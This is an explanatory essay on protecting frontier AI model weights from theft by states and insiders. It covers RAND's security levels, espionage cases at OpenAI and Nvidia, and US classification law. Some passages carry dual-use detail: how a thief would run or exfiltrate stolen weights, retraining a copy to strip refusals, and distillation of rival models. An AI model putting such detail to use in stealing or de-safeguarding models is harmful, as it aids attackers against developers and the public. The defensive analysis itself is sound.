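# Whether classification, clearances and counterintelligence make frontier model weights more secure

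## What are model weights, and how well are they guarded now?

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence model. A large language model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude has hundreds of billions of them or more. Its developer stores them as files, and anyone who copies those files can run the model elsewhere with the right hardware. The handful of companies that build the most capable models are called frontier developers. Their weights would be valuable to a business rival. They would also be valuable to a foreign intelligence service, since the best models can help people break into computer systems.

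States have long guarded their secrets with tools that companies mostly lack, such as classification, security clearances and counterintelligence services. Some people argue that only a state can keep model weights away from another state, and that frontier AI should therefore be protected like nuclear designs. Others answer that state control would attract more spies and reduce the number of people allowed to do the work, and that state security agencies have lost some of their own most valuable secrets. The dispute is partly about history and partly about law, but understanding it starts with knowing what the weight files are.

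### What a thief gets

A developer makes weights by running huge amounts of text and other data through a model and adjusting the numbers, a little at a time, until its predictions improve. This is expensive. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study led by Sella Nevo at the American research organization RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those sums leave out years of research into how to train such models.

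Someone who copies the finished weights skips all of it. The copy works exactly as well as the original, which stays where it was, so the owner may not notice the theft. The owner can never get the copy back or be sure how many more exist. A company can close the account of a customer it catches misusing its model through its online service, but it can't shut off a copy in someone else's data center. That copy runs without the company's filters and monitoring, and the new holder can retrain it to remove any remaining refusals.

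According to RAND, the thief still needs computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure the weights fit into. Engineers might infer the architecture from the weights. In 2024, RAND estimated running costs at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or less than seven dollars per million words.

A stolen model may cost little to run, but it needs many specialized chips. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each, for example, would fill two terabytes, and just holding it in memory would take at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each. The thief also needs software that splits the model across those chips and passes data between them. Free programs do this for published models, but competent engineers would have to adapt one to the stolen model's architecture. These requirements would defeat most amateurs. A state with its own AI industry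 could meet them with routine work, though a shortage of chips could limit how many copies it runs at once.

The size of model weights helps the defender in one respect, because exfiltration, the moving of data out of a protected system without permission, takes longer when there is more data. Two terabytes take about four and a half hours to send at one gigabit per second, and half a year at one megabit per second. A developer can therefore make theft over the network slow and conspicuous by limiting outbound bandwidth, provided that nobody can reach the machines with a portable drive, since a pocket-sized one can hold two terabytes.

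### The state's tools

Classification is a government's formal marking of information as secret, with rules on who may see it and how they must keep it. The United States has three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, based on how much damage disclosure would do to national security. The marking protects information only through the measures it triggers, such as approved storage, approved networks and criminal penalties. The weights of commercial models are legally trade secrets, meaning valuable business information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret.

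A security clearance is a government's decision, after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with classified information. Investigators look into foreign ties, debts, drug use, criminal records and honesty, on the theory that these help predict who will betray a secret or give in to pressure.

Under the need-to-know rule, people with a clearance may see only the secrets their job requires, and anyone who asks for access must show that they need it.

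Compartmentation splits a secret into parts with separate access lists, so one person's betrayal exposes only one part. People handle the most sensitive American intelligence in a SCIF, a room or building accredited for the purpose, with controls on entry, devices and stray electronic emissions. The computers inside may be air-gapped, meaning their network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network.

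Counterintelligence is the work of finding, misleading or stopping foreign spies. Much of it involves watching for them at home, and the rest takes place abroad. A service with its own source inside a foreign spy agency can learn whom that agency has recruited, which no amount of vetting would reveal. The other tools exist largely because of insiders, people with authorized access who steal or leak, whether recruited or acting alone, while counterintelligence targets the recruiters.

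### RAND's five Security Levels

Most people in the field use RAND's measure of how secure model weights are. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including information security specialists from national security agencies, staff of frontier AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. They then compiled a list of 38 attack vectors, or ways someone could reach the weights. Some are ordinary hacking, such as using stolen passwords or exploiting unpatched software. Others call for a spy service to bribe or blackmail an engineer, plant an agent among the job applicants, or tamper with hardware before it arrives.

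RAND listed an attack vector if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts said attackers had used it in secret. The experts also estimated how feasible each vector was for each of five classes of attacker, and RAND averaged their answers. The framework is therefore organized expert judgment, some of it about events that outsiders cannot check. It is not based on a count of attacks on AI companies because too few have been made public.

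The five classes of attacker, which RAND calls operational capacities, each have a matching Security Level.

| Attacker | Rough scale of the operation | Level that should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | SL3 |
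| Standard operations of leading state hacking and spy agencies | A hundred people from varied professions, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 |
| Top-priority operations of the most capable states | A thousand people, some with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

At SL3, a developer keeps its copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and gives few people access to them. Nearly everyone else works through narrow interfaces that return the model's answers but never the weights. This costs money and frustrates researchers, but it still resembles corporate security.

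SL4 has to hold against state agencies, which can tap communication lines, compel companies on their own territory to help, send people into buildings, and stockpile software flaws unknown to the software's makers. The defender has to assume that some machine on the network is already compromised and that a colleague may be working for the other side, and to design the defenses so that neither is enough to steal the weights.

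SL5 must hold even against attackers who know things about hardware and software that no public expert knows. Well-written code can't be trusted to stop them, so the long-term measures RAND proposed are physical: hard limits on how much data can leave the place where the weights are stored, purpose-built hardware that lets users query a model without exposing it, and completely isolated networks for training and research. A later project, the SL5 Standard, tries to turn this top level into engineering requirements. RAND claims only that SL5 could plausibly stop most operations by such attackers.

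RAND's scale grades defenses by which attackers they would stop, regardless of the weights' legal status. A private company could in principle reach SL4 with nothing classified, and a government laboratory with cleared staff could fall short of it. RAND also assumed that a commercial model must be available online to its customers around the clock, which rules out the simplest remedy, taking the model offline.

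### Secrets that fit in a conversation

Besides its weights, a frontier developer has to hide its algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the RAND framework to these insights. It reports that between 2012 and 2023, algorithmic improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year.

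A stolen set of weights is a single model that will become outdated. A rival who learns how the developer made it can also build the next one, given enough chips and data. Such insights are also far easier to steal than weights. They are in code, documents, chat channels and people's heads, and some can be conveyed by a few lines of code or a glance at a screen, so bandwidth limits don't stop them from leaking.

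The study lists 44 attack vectors in nine categories. Its most telling result is that the participating experts rated spying through human contacts, and exploiting weaknesses in the defender's staff and procedures, as highly feasible for attackers at every level, including amateurs. An employee can reveal secrets just by saying too much at a conference. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore make compartmentation the central principle of their own five levels, which parallel those for weights. At the top two levels they expect isolated facilities, vetting to government standards, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication, some of which may need government help.

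Weights and insights therefore call for different government security measures. Technical and physical controls can provide much of the protection for weights. Protecting insights depends almost entirely on people, so it requires clearances and need-to-know rules, and it hinders research the most. A company need not protect both equally. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that protects its weights at level 4 but its insights only at level 2, because it thinks spies are more likely to target the weights. However, anyone who obtains the weights can work out some of the methods behind them.

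Distillation is a third way to acquire a rival model's abilities, and it doesn't require stealing the weights. A company asks a competitor's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The NSA, CISA and the FBI have warned that China-based AI companies do this to American frontier models, according to Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*. The copy is imperfect, but even a developer that reached SL5 could lose ground this way as long as it sold access to the public.

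### Where the developers stand

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The paper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, told the paper that the two are "not even fully at Rand SL-3." The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* similarly estimates that frontier companies in general are at roughly SL3.

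Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This is a reasonable complaint about precision, because an outsider cannot count who holds which credentials or test whether an alarm goes off. The ratings could be too high or too low, and one of "just below 3" may well be wrong by half a level.

The objection seems less likely to clear Anthropic of the main finding, because the company had already conceded it. According to Faisal, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, described two kinds of attacker as "out of scope" for the company's current safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and states that use novel chains of zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers). Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, met the bar for defending against these attackers, and that it was investing heavily to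 reach it. The report covers events only up to July 15, as the commentator Zvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, so some of that investment may have improved the company's safeguards since.

"Out of scope" means that the company does not claim to stop these attackers, though they might still fail. The exclusion is broad because it covers insiders with deep access to the weights, the people a foreign service would most like to recruit. Some of them may not work for the developer, since frontier models commonly run on cloud companies' machines.

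The changes Rosen says are needed also appear in the upper RAND levels: cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control of the supply chain, and restricting what employees can access. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, notes that these measures would slow the development of new models. Companies racing each other therefore have a strong reason to delay them. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more."

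AI companies have been imitating state security practices, down to the vocabulary. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and walled off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces," and since August 2025 a man with nearly 24 years at the FBI has run its corporate security. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for roles that monitor its own staff. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the building where the company develops its most advanced AI. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) collects these details, most of them from another Financial Times article. It also cites Anthropic's stock market filing, in which the company says that people using false identities have applied to it for jobs and that it expects more of them. There is no public information on how much protection these measures add.

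Meanwhile, attacks are getting easier to carry out. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 through August 2026 in which attackers used the company's Claude models, and concludes that AI lets them work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) recounts how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI that same September. They used Claude and were taking part in a bug-hunting program, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026). Breaking into a company does not by itself give access to its weights, which sit behind further barriers. But RAND set its thresholds in 2024 in terms of people, months and dollars, and if three people with a good model can now do what once took ten, a defense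 that deserved an SL3 rating then may deserve a lower one today.

### The public record of theft

The International AI Safety Report 2026 found no publicly confirmed theft of frontier model weights as of December 2025, and none of the 2026 incidents described here was one.

RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. In early 2023, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within days the weights were on the open internet. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. Neither leak required hacking, because both companies had given the weights to outsiders, any one of whom could release them.

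Other breaches did not reach the weights. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took information about its technology. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labeling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used it to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route stayed open for several weeks, that Anthropic shut it within 90 minutes of finding out, and that nobody took weights or customer data.

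In that episode, contractors used a leading Anthropic model without authorization for weeks, and the company did not notice until it received a tip from outside. Weights are presumably watched more closely than a contractor's access key, but the contractors had none of a spy agency's training in covering their tracks. A state that had copied a model would have good reason to keep quiet. The victim might never know, and if it did, the public might not hear of it soon. American securities rules require listed companies to disclose serious cyber incidents within days, but they let the Attorney General delay disclosure on national security grounds.

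## What can a state add that a company cannot?

Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors were misusing its models. Intelligence services actively look for such tips, including in places where no company can go. Some of their other tools, such as guarded rooms and access lists, have close commercial equivalents. How much a developer needs a government therefore depends on which attack it is trying to stop.

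### Spying on the spies

A foreign service might recruit an engineer who already works for an AI company, has a clean record and opens only the files the job requires. Vetting and software that looks for unusual behavior would probably miss this person, but an officer of the foreign service who changes sides could identify the engineer. Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer who spied for France in the early 1980s, named more than 200 Soviet officers who collected Western technology. He also supplied over 100 leads to people they had recruited, according to Gus Weiss, a White House official who worked on the case.

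A state can run agents inside the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency, and no company can buy or imitate that capability. Commercial intelligence firms may expose a careless job applicant by searching patents, company registries and résumés for hidden ties to a foreign military, but they don't run agents inside the ministry.

Surveillance warrants become useful once someone is under suspicion. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, the FBI can ask a court that sits in secret for permission to tap a suspect's phone or search their home. It must show probable cause that the suspect is an agent of a foreign power. Outside the United States, American agencies can intercept foreigners' communications without an individual warrant. An employer can monitor its own laptops, chat channels and doors, but it can't tap an employee's private phone or the phone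 of the foreign officer they are talking to.

An agency that learns of an attack in advance can also warn the target, for example by naming the software flaw that the hackers plan to use or the job applicant who is using a false identity. Companies produce some warnings of their own. Google has a large in-house group that tracks hackers, as its vice president told a House subcommittee (Joyce 2026, *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*). Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, share information about threats through an industry nonprofit, the Frontier Model Forum, according to its director, Meserole (2026). These groups learn mostly from what attackers have already done on networks that the companies can see, whereas an intelligence agency can sometimes learn of an attack while it is still being planned.

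Getting such a warning to a company is hard. The details often reveal how the agency found out, so the agency classifies them, and then only a cleared person in an approved room may read them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang observed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that security agencies seldom tell private firms what they know about foreign infiltration methods. Axios reported that Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, asked lawmakers for "good and quick and sensitive channels" for sharing information about threats. Military investigators say they help companies guard against spies, but some executives call that help one-sided (DiMolfetta, *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage*, 2026).

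### Rooms, compartments and government hackers

A SCIF protects mainly against eavesdropping and smuggling. Staff leave their phones outside, the walls muffle speech, and technicians sweep for hidden microphones. The US government publishes the construction standards, so a company can build an equivalent room for its own secrets. But only a government official can accredit the room, and an agency has to sponsor the request, normally because it has classified work for the company. For a firm that only wants to guard trade secrets, accreditation adds little beyond the inspections that come with it.

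Electronic equipment also gives off faint signals, through the air and along power lines, from which a well-equipped eavesdropper can reconstruct data. An eavesdropper is unlikely to collect two terabytes of weights this way, but might collect a 32-byte encryption key that could unlock an already stolen copy of the weights. Governments have technology in this area that companies lack. Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study of weight security, writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the US government has declined to share some of its methods for making hardware resist tampering. Nevo wants agencies to license or release such technology, along with their methods for controlling emissions, and to run test sites where specialists attack AI hardware.

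Even with that technology, the government has no suitable building. Nevo writes that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state. A SCIF is usually a place for people to read, talk and work at computers, whereas an AI data center is an industrial plant full of chips that need constant repair, with parts arriving from suppliers all over the world.

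The strictest American compartments are special access programs, which only a few top officials can create. The government keeps the existence of some of them secret. Defense contractors work inside these programs, so private employees can take part. A company can copy the access lists and code names, and Meta's closed building is a kind of compartment. But a company has less power than the state over people who leave. Much of the American AI industry is in California, where noncompete agreements are generally void, so an engineer can join a rival while still remembering the secrets. The old employer can sue over trade secrets. The state can also threaten prison, though it is uncertain how much that threat deters people.

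Finally, a state can test companies' defenses with its own hackers. Companies already pay outsiders to attack them, as OpenAI does through the program that Hacktron joined. Nevo proposes more aggressive quarterly exercises in which the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack strategically important AI systems using undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and deception. The agencies would also get a real employee's credentials to find out how much damage a traitor could do. Commercial testers can use each of these methods to some extent, with the client's permission, but they lack the agencies' stock of software flaws and their experience of using such methods against other countries.

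Part of the state's advantage may be shrinking. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, written testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, Feith points out that frontier models can help defenders find vulnerabilities, including in the AI companies' own systems. A developer can use its strongest model before anyone else, so it may find many software flaws without the NSA. The agency also has a conflict of interest, because once it shows a developer a flaw and the software's maker fixes it, American spies can no longer use that flaw abroad.

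### The companies' own spy-catchers

Besides walling off their offices, AI companies are hiring more people to catch spies. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) cites figures that Reuters compiled from Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm. Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026, and the chip designer Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year.

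The companies have also recruited former senior intelligence officials. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, who ran cybersecurity at the NSA.

Hiring figures measure effort, and a company starting from almost nothing can triple its hiring and still have a small team. The recruits know how a foreign service picks and approaches a target, which helps them train staff and decide which oddities to investigate. They can't bring their old agency's informants with them, and they can keep reading its secret reports only if they hold a clearance and the agency chooses to share. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who now runs a security firm, told Reuters that demand for experienced people exceeds supply. The companies are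 therefore probably taking some of these people from the agencies that would have to help them.

### A recorder behind the television

In the autumn of 2026, a company's security staff and the FBI both worked on one case. The details below are prosecutors' allegations, which no court had tested by late October.

The Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes how OpenAI staff found an audio recorder on about September 30, 2026. It was in a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. OpenAI concluded it had been there for about two days. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. Security cameras had filmed him near the room on several dates,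 although he had no authority to enter it for meetings. OpenAI identified him as the person responsible, fired him and went to the FBI, which arrested him on October 9.

*OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (ABC News, 2026) describes a memo in which prosecutors argued that Alfozan should stay in jail. They wrote that throughout 2025 and 2026 he exchanged WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join a new AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. Alfozan allegedly replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested. He had booked a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia for October 12, three days after the arrest. His wife left on a flight that the Saudi government allegedly paid for. Alfozan's lawyers declined to comment. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source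 code or customer data.

If the allegations are true, OpenAI found the recorder itself and used ordinary cameras to link it to Alfozan. No public account mentions a government warning, although the messages to the royal family went back more than a year. The FBI then arrested Alfozan, which OpenAI had no power to do. OpenAI could have fired him, but it could not have stopped him from boarding the plane. He was charged under the federal wiretap law with using a device to intercept conversations. The same law would forbid OpenAI to hide a microphone in a suspect's apartment.

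The bug was meant to pick up conversations in a room where, according to the complaint, executives discussed research, product plans and dealings with the government. SCIF rules might have protected those discussions, since they call for regular sweeps and control of every device in the room. A company can adopt both measures without anyone's permission.

### A warning that went nowhere

In the Nvidia affair, by contrast, the government reportedly had the information and the company did not.

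American intelligence agencies reportedly concluded that Alice Huang, a senior executive at the Singapore data center company Megaspeed, was passing information to Beijing. She was close to Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips run most of the world's frontier AI models. US officials believe that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited her, and surveillance reportedly showed her sending the information, Ma writes. China denies any espionage. Megaspeed has begun an internal investigation, according to the Free Press Journal's *Alice Huang, Close Friend Of Nvidia’s Jensen Huang* (2026).

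On May 13, 2026, President Trump was flying to Beijing and had asked for Nvidia's Jensen Huang to join the trip during a stop in Alaska. Before Huang boarded, Marco Rubio, then both secretary of state and national security adviser, told Trump about intelligence on a woman suspected of spying, according to a New York Times investigation recounted in *The Spy, the Chipmaker, and the President* (Sellers, 2026). Trump later said that nobody had flagged her as a possible spy, but *Trump's claim he was never warned about Nvidia spy suspect unravels* (Raw Story, 2026) reports that people with knowledge of the intelligence told the Times he had received at least two warnings. Trump reportedly did not tell Huang what the agencies had found (Esposito, 2026, *Trump's Billionaire Pal Targeted in Mystery Woman Spy Plot*).

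A state can add investigative powers and intelligence that a company lacks. Companies can run background checks, but US law bars most private employers from requiring polygraph tests, and they have no access to classified intelligence about foreign spies. A government can use both when it vets people for clearances, and its counterintelligence agencies can warn a lab that a foreign service is targeting its staff. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, concludes that protecting weights against the most capable state attackers will probably require help from the national security community.

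The public evidence against Alice Huang is mostly what unnamed officials told reporters, so outsiders can't judge how good it is. If the reports are right, American agencies did something no company can do, learning whom a foreign service had recruited, but the warning went no further than the president. There can be sound reasons not to warn a target, since he might tell the suspect or change his behavior in a way that exposes the source. Those reasons don't explain why the chief executive kept his access to the president and other senior officials, as Ma reports he did.

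Nvidia's security staff were in a poor position to help because they worked for the executive who ran the company. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that by the time a security professional raises concerns, the executive may be too emotionally invested to listen. He recommended giving other people a way to intervene. A government is outside that chain of command, which should be an advantage, but in this case that advantage depended on one official's willingness to act.

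### Were the agencies paying attention?

On July 21, 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. The hearing was part of a yearlong review of the threats facing the country 25 years after September 11, according to the committee's *Chairman Crawford, Rep. Stefanik Open Full Committee Hearing* (2026).

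Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports testimony from two former officials. H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, said the long campaign against terrorism had drawn people away from tracking Chinese attempts to place spies in American firms. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said frontier AI companies would now be a prime target for Chinese intelligence, and that the most important secrets would no longer be held only by the government. Recent executive orders had told the FBI and the intelligence agencies to protect quantum computing research from spies. The White House had also directed national security agencies to help safeguard AI, but had not set up a comparable dedicated counterintelligence program for it.

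The witnesses had left government, and people who make a career in security tend to argue for more funding. But their complaint is hard to dismiss, because the agencies' own warnings about Nvidia went unused that same spring. By October, after the Alfozan arrest, the FBI's director was calling the protection of American AI one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities, but no published figures show how many agents work on it.

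### How far should the state go?

The best-known case for state protection is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He argued that no private company can withstand a full effort by Chinese intelligence, and that only a government can combine intense vetting and the threat of prison with the know-how of an agency like the NSA. He proposed that researchers work in SCIFs under constant monitoring, that data centers be air-gapped and guarded like military bases, and that the NSA keep trying to break in to test the security. He expected some form of government project to take over the most advanced AI work by 2027 or 2028.

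In a later, more modest proposal published by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Nevo wants the government to spend two or three years developing the means to reach SL5, without yet deciding to use them. Nevo argues that competition already gives companies a reason to put off costly security, and that each bears only a fraction of the harm if a foreign state steals or sabotages its model. The White House would coordinate the effort. The Pentagon's research agency would work on software that can be mathematically proven secure, while other agencies would map the hardware supply chain and design background checks for people with sensitive access. Companies could adopt the results voluntarily, or the government could require them later.

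The data center is the expensive part. Nevo would start with a feasibility study, then build small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train new ones. Full-scale centers would come last and cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and operate them through partnerships with industry, like the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think SL5, the top of the scale, is the wrong target. They call security that holds against a superpower "implausible" and would settle for defenses against well-funded terrorists and against insiders who leak out of ideology, which is closer to SL3 than to SL5. They worry most about the public release of a model that could help build biological weapons, because terrorists could then use it too.

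They argue that closing every route for espionage could take years of extreme focus. At most American AI companies, they write, Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers, and many other employees would struggle to get a clearance. Removing these people would send their skills abroad, and everyone left would have to move somewhere isolated. Under the paper's theory of deterrence, the great powers hold back from a bid for AI dominance because each knows that the others could sabotage it, and a sealed facility would look like the start of such a bid and invite attack.

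The argument about staff is strong against Aschenbrenner's plan, which would put the whole research workforce inside the secure perimeter, but weaker against a vault for weights, because researchers could stay outside and use narrow interfaces like those at SL3. Nevo's data centers would admit only the vetted people needed to run them. Algorithmic insights would stay about as exposed as before. The deterrence argument is about whether such security would be wise, and it persuades only readers who accept the theory behind it. Nevo largely agrees with the claim about time and effort, writing that if American security depended on keeping these systems from hostile states tomorrow, the country would still be years from being able to do so.

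### Help without ownership

A state can use most of its unique powers to protect a private company. The FBI did not need to own OpenAI, or classify anything OpenAI had made, to arrest Alfozan. The same is true of informants abroad, surveillance warrants, warnings and test attacks by the NSA. Even Hendrycks and colleagues, who reject the fortress, want the government to share threat intelligence, require penetration tests and loosen the employment laws that limit background checks. They also want it to tell AI companies about people other developers fired as serious security risks.

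Feith proposes that when a company's technology becomes important enough to attract foreign spies, the US government should offer the company a named counterintelligence contact, better intelligence and voluntary security assessments. The company would face stricter duties only if it took classified information or sensitive contracts. Feith writes that the government currently has no systematic way of noticing when a company's technology has become that important.

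The case for state ownership is strongest where the cost is too great for any company that has to compete, and the SL5 data center is the clearest example. Even there, the government could own the building while the developer kept the model.

Accredited SCIFs and special access programs exist to protect classified information. A developer can imitate them at any time, but to get the official versions and the legal penalties that come with them, it would have to bring the model, or some of the work done with it, into the classification system.

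## Can a government classify a model that a company built?

An American official can't classify a model simply because it is dangerous. The government also needs a legal connection to the information, and it usually has no such connection to a model that a company trained with its own money. Some laws let the government impose secrecy on private work, but Congress wrote them for nuclear weapons and patents.

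### What the classification order covers

Most classification rests on the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The order still defined the system in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), a post by the head of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification.

The order sets four conditions for classifying something new. The official must hold written authority to classify. The government must own or control the information, or have produced it, either directly or through someone working on its behalf. The information must fall into one of eight subject areas. Finally, the official must reasonably expect its release to damage national security and be able to describe the damage.

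A frontier model could probably meet the order's conditions on subject and damage. The eligible subjects include cryptology, system vulnerabilities, and scientific and technological matters related to national security. If a model is good at finding software flaws, an official could easily describe the harm if a foreign power got it. The order also covers material in any physical form, which includes a file of model weights.

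Executive Order 13526 does not cover private weights, however dangerous they are, because it defines "information" as material that the government owns, produced or controls. Officials may classify a collection of unclassified items that together reveal something new, but only if the items meet that same definition. This limit matters because a model trained on public text somewhat resembles such a collection. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* likewise describes the policy's aim as protecting "government-held information."

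Even where the government has a connection to the information, officials may not classify it to restrain competition, and they may not classify basic scientific research that is "not clearly related to the national security." The limit on classifying research would protect most academic work on how neural networks learn, but probably not a new method of breaking codes.

A president could delete the ownership condition from the order, but that alone would give the government little power over a company, because an executive order mainly instructs the executive branch. A president needs authority from the Constitution or Congress to impose duties on a company that hasn't agreed to them. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no such authority when he seized most of the country's steel mills to avert a strike during the Korean War.

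### Contract, purchase or takeover

A contract is the simplest way to bring a model under the order. If an agency paid a developer to train a model, the developer would be producing the weights for the government, and the agency could classify them from the start. Defense companies build spy satellites on these terms.

Under the order, a contractor who unexpectedly discovers something they believe needs classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. The ownership condition still applies, so a developer with one Pentagon contract would not expose all its commercial research to classification.

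It is less clear whether the government can classify a model by purchasing it. Agencies normally buy access to a commercial model or a license to run a copy, while the developer keeps ownership and continues to sell it to others. An agency can classify what it does with its copy, but that probably doesn't make the original a government secret. To classify the original, the government would have to buy the model outright or buy the right to decide who else may have it.

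An agency might also train its copy further on classified documents. The new weights could then contain secrets that a skilled user might extract. Under the order, classified information stays classified when restated in a new form, so the agency would have to treat the retrained copy as classified. The commercial version, which was not trained on those documents, would stay unclassified.

Congress could authorize a takeover of a developer, but the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay the owners fair compensation, which for a leading developer would be an enormous sum. A president might instead try the Defense Production Act of 1950, which presidents have used to make companies fill government orders before private ones. Forcing a developer to accept a contract for a classified model would require a broad reading of that law, and the company could challenge it in court.

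"Control" is the vaguest term in the ownership condition, and the order's list of definitions doesn't include it. If a company agreed to let an agency decide who could see a model and where it could run, the agency might claim to control the weights even though the company still owned them.

### Secret from birth

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, like the 1946 law it replaced, restricts nuclear information no matter who owns it, wrote it or paid for it. The law's category of "restricted data" covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and on the use of those materials to produce energy, unless the government has released the data from the category. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted even if nobody has marked the document. Executive Order 13526 leaves this separate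 system in place.

Under the Act's wording, a physicist who works out a bomb design at home has produced restricted data, and a commercial model that works one out presumably has too. The government could argue that weights which reliably yield such designs are themselves restricted data, though that would be a bold reading of a law written when records were kept on paper. The Act gives the government no authority over a model whose danger lies in hacking or biology.

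Congress could pass a similar law for AI, but it would have trouble deciding what to cover. In 1946, almost everyone who knew how to build an atomic bomb had worked on one for a government. Modern AI grew out of private laboratories and published research, and companies have released many capable models for anyone to download. The law would need a threshold, such as the computing power used in training or a score on a test of dangerous abilities, and officials would have to keep moving it as ordinary models improved.

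The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also applies to private work, but only through the patent system. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defense agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. The inventor can claim compensation. About 6,000 of these orders have been in force in recent years, many on government-funded inventions.

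The NSA has used the Act against academic cryptography. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device and received a secrecy order at the agency's request. The government withdrew the order within months, after protests from the university and in the press.

A developer can easily avoid this law. It does not need a patent to run a model, and a company that relies on trade secrets has good reason not to seek one, because a patent would require it to publish how the invention works. A secrecy order might cover a new chip design or training method that a company tried to patent, but it would be almost useless for weights.

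### *The Progressive* and the hydrogen bomb

In 1979 the US government tested in court whether it could keep privately assembled information secret. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a clearance, had worked out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb from public documents, interviews and tours of weapons plants. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish his article explaining it. The Department of Energy said the article contained restricted data, and the government sued to stop publication.

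The magazine argued that the information was already public and that the First Amendment protected the article. The government replied that even if the pieces were public, nobody had put them together in this way. Judge Robert Warren sided with the government and issued a preliminary injunction in March, finding that publication could cause grave and irreparable harm.

The injunction held for about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, containing much of the same material. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published Morland's article that November. No appeals court ruled on whether the government may treat privately produced information as born secret.

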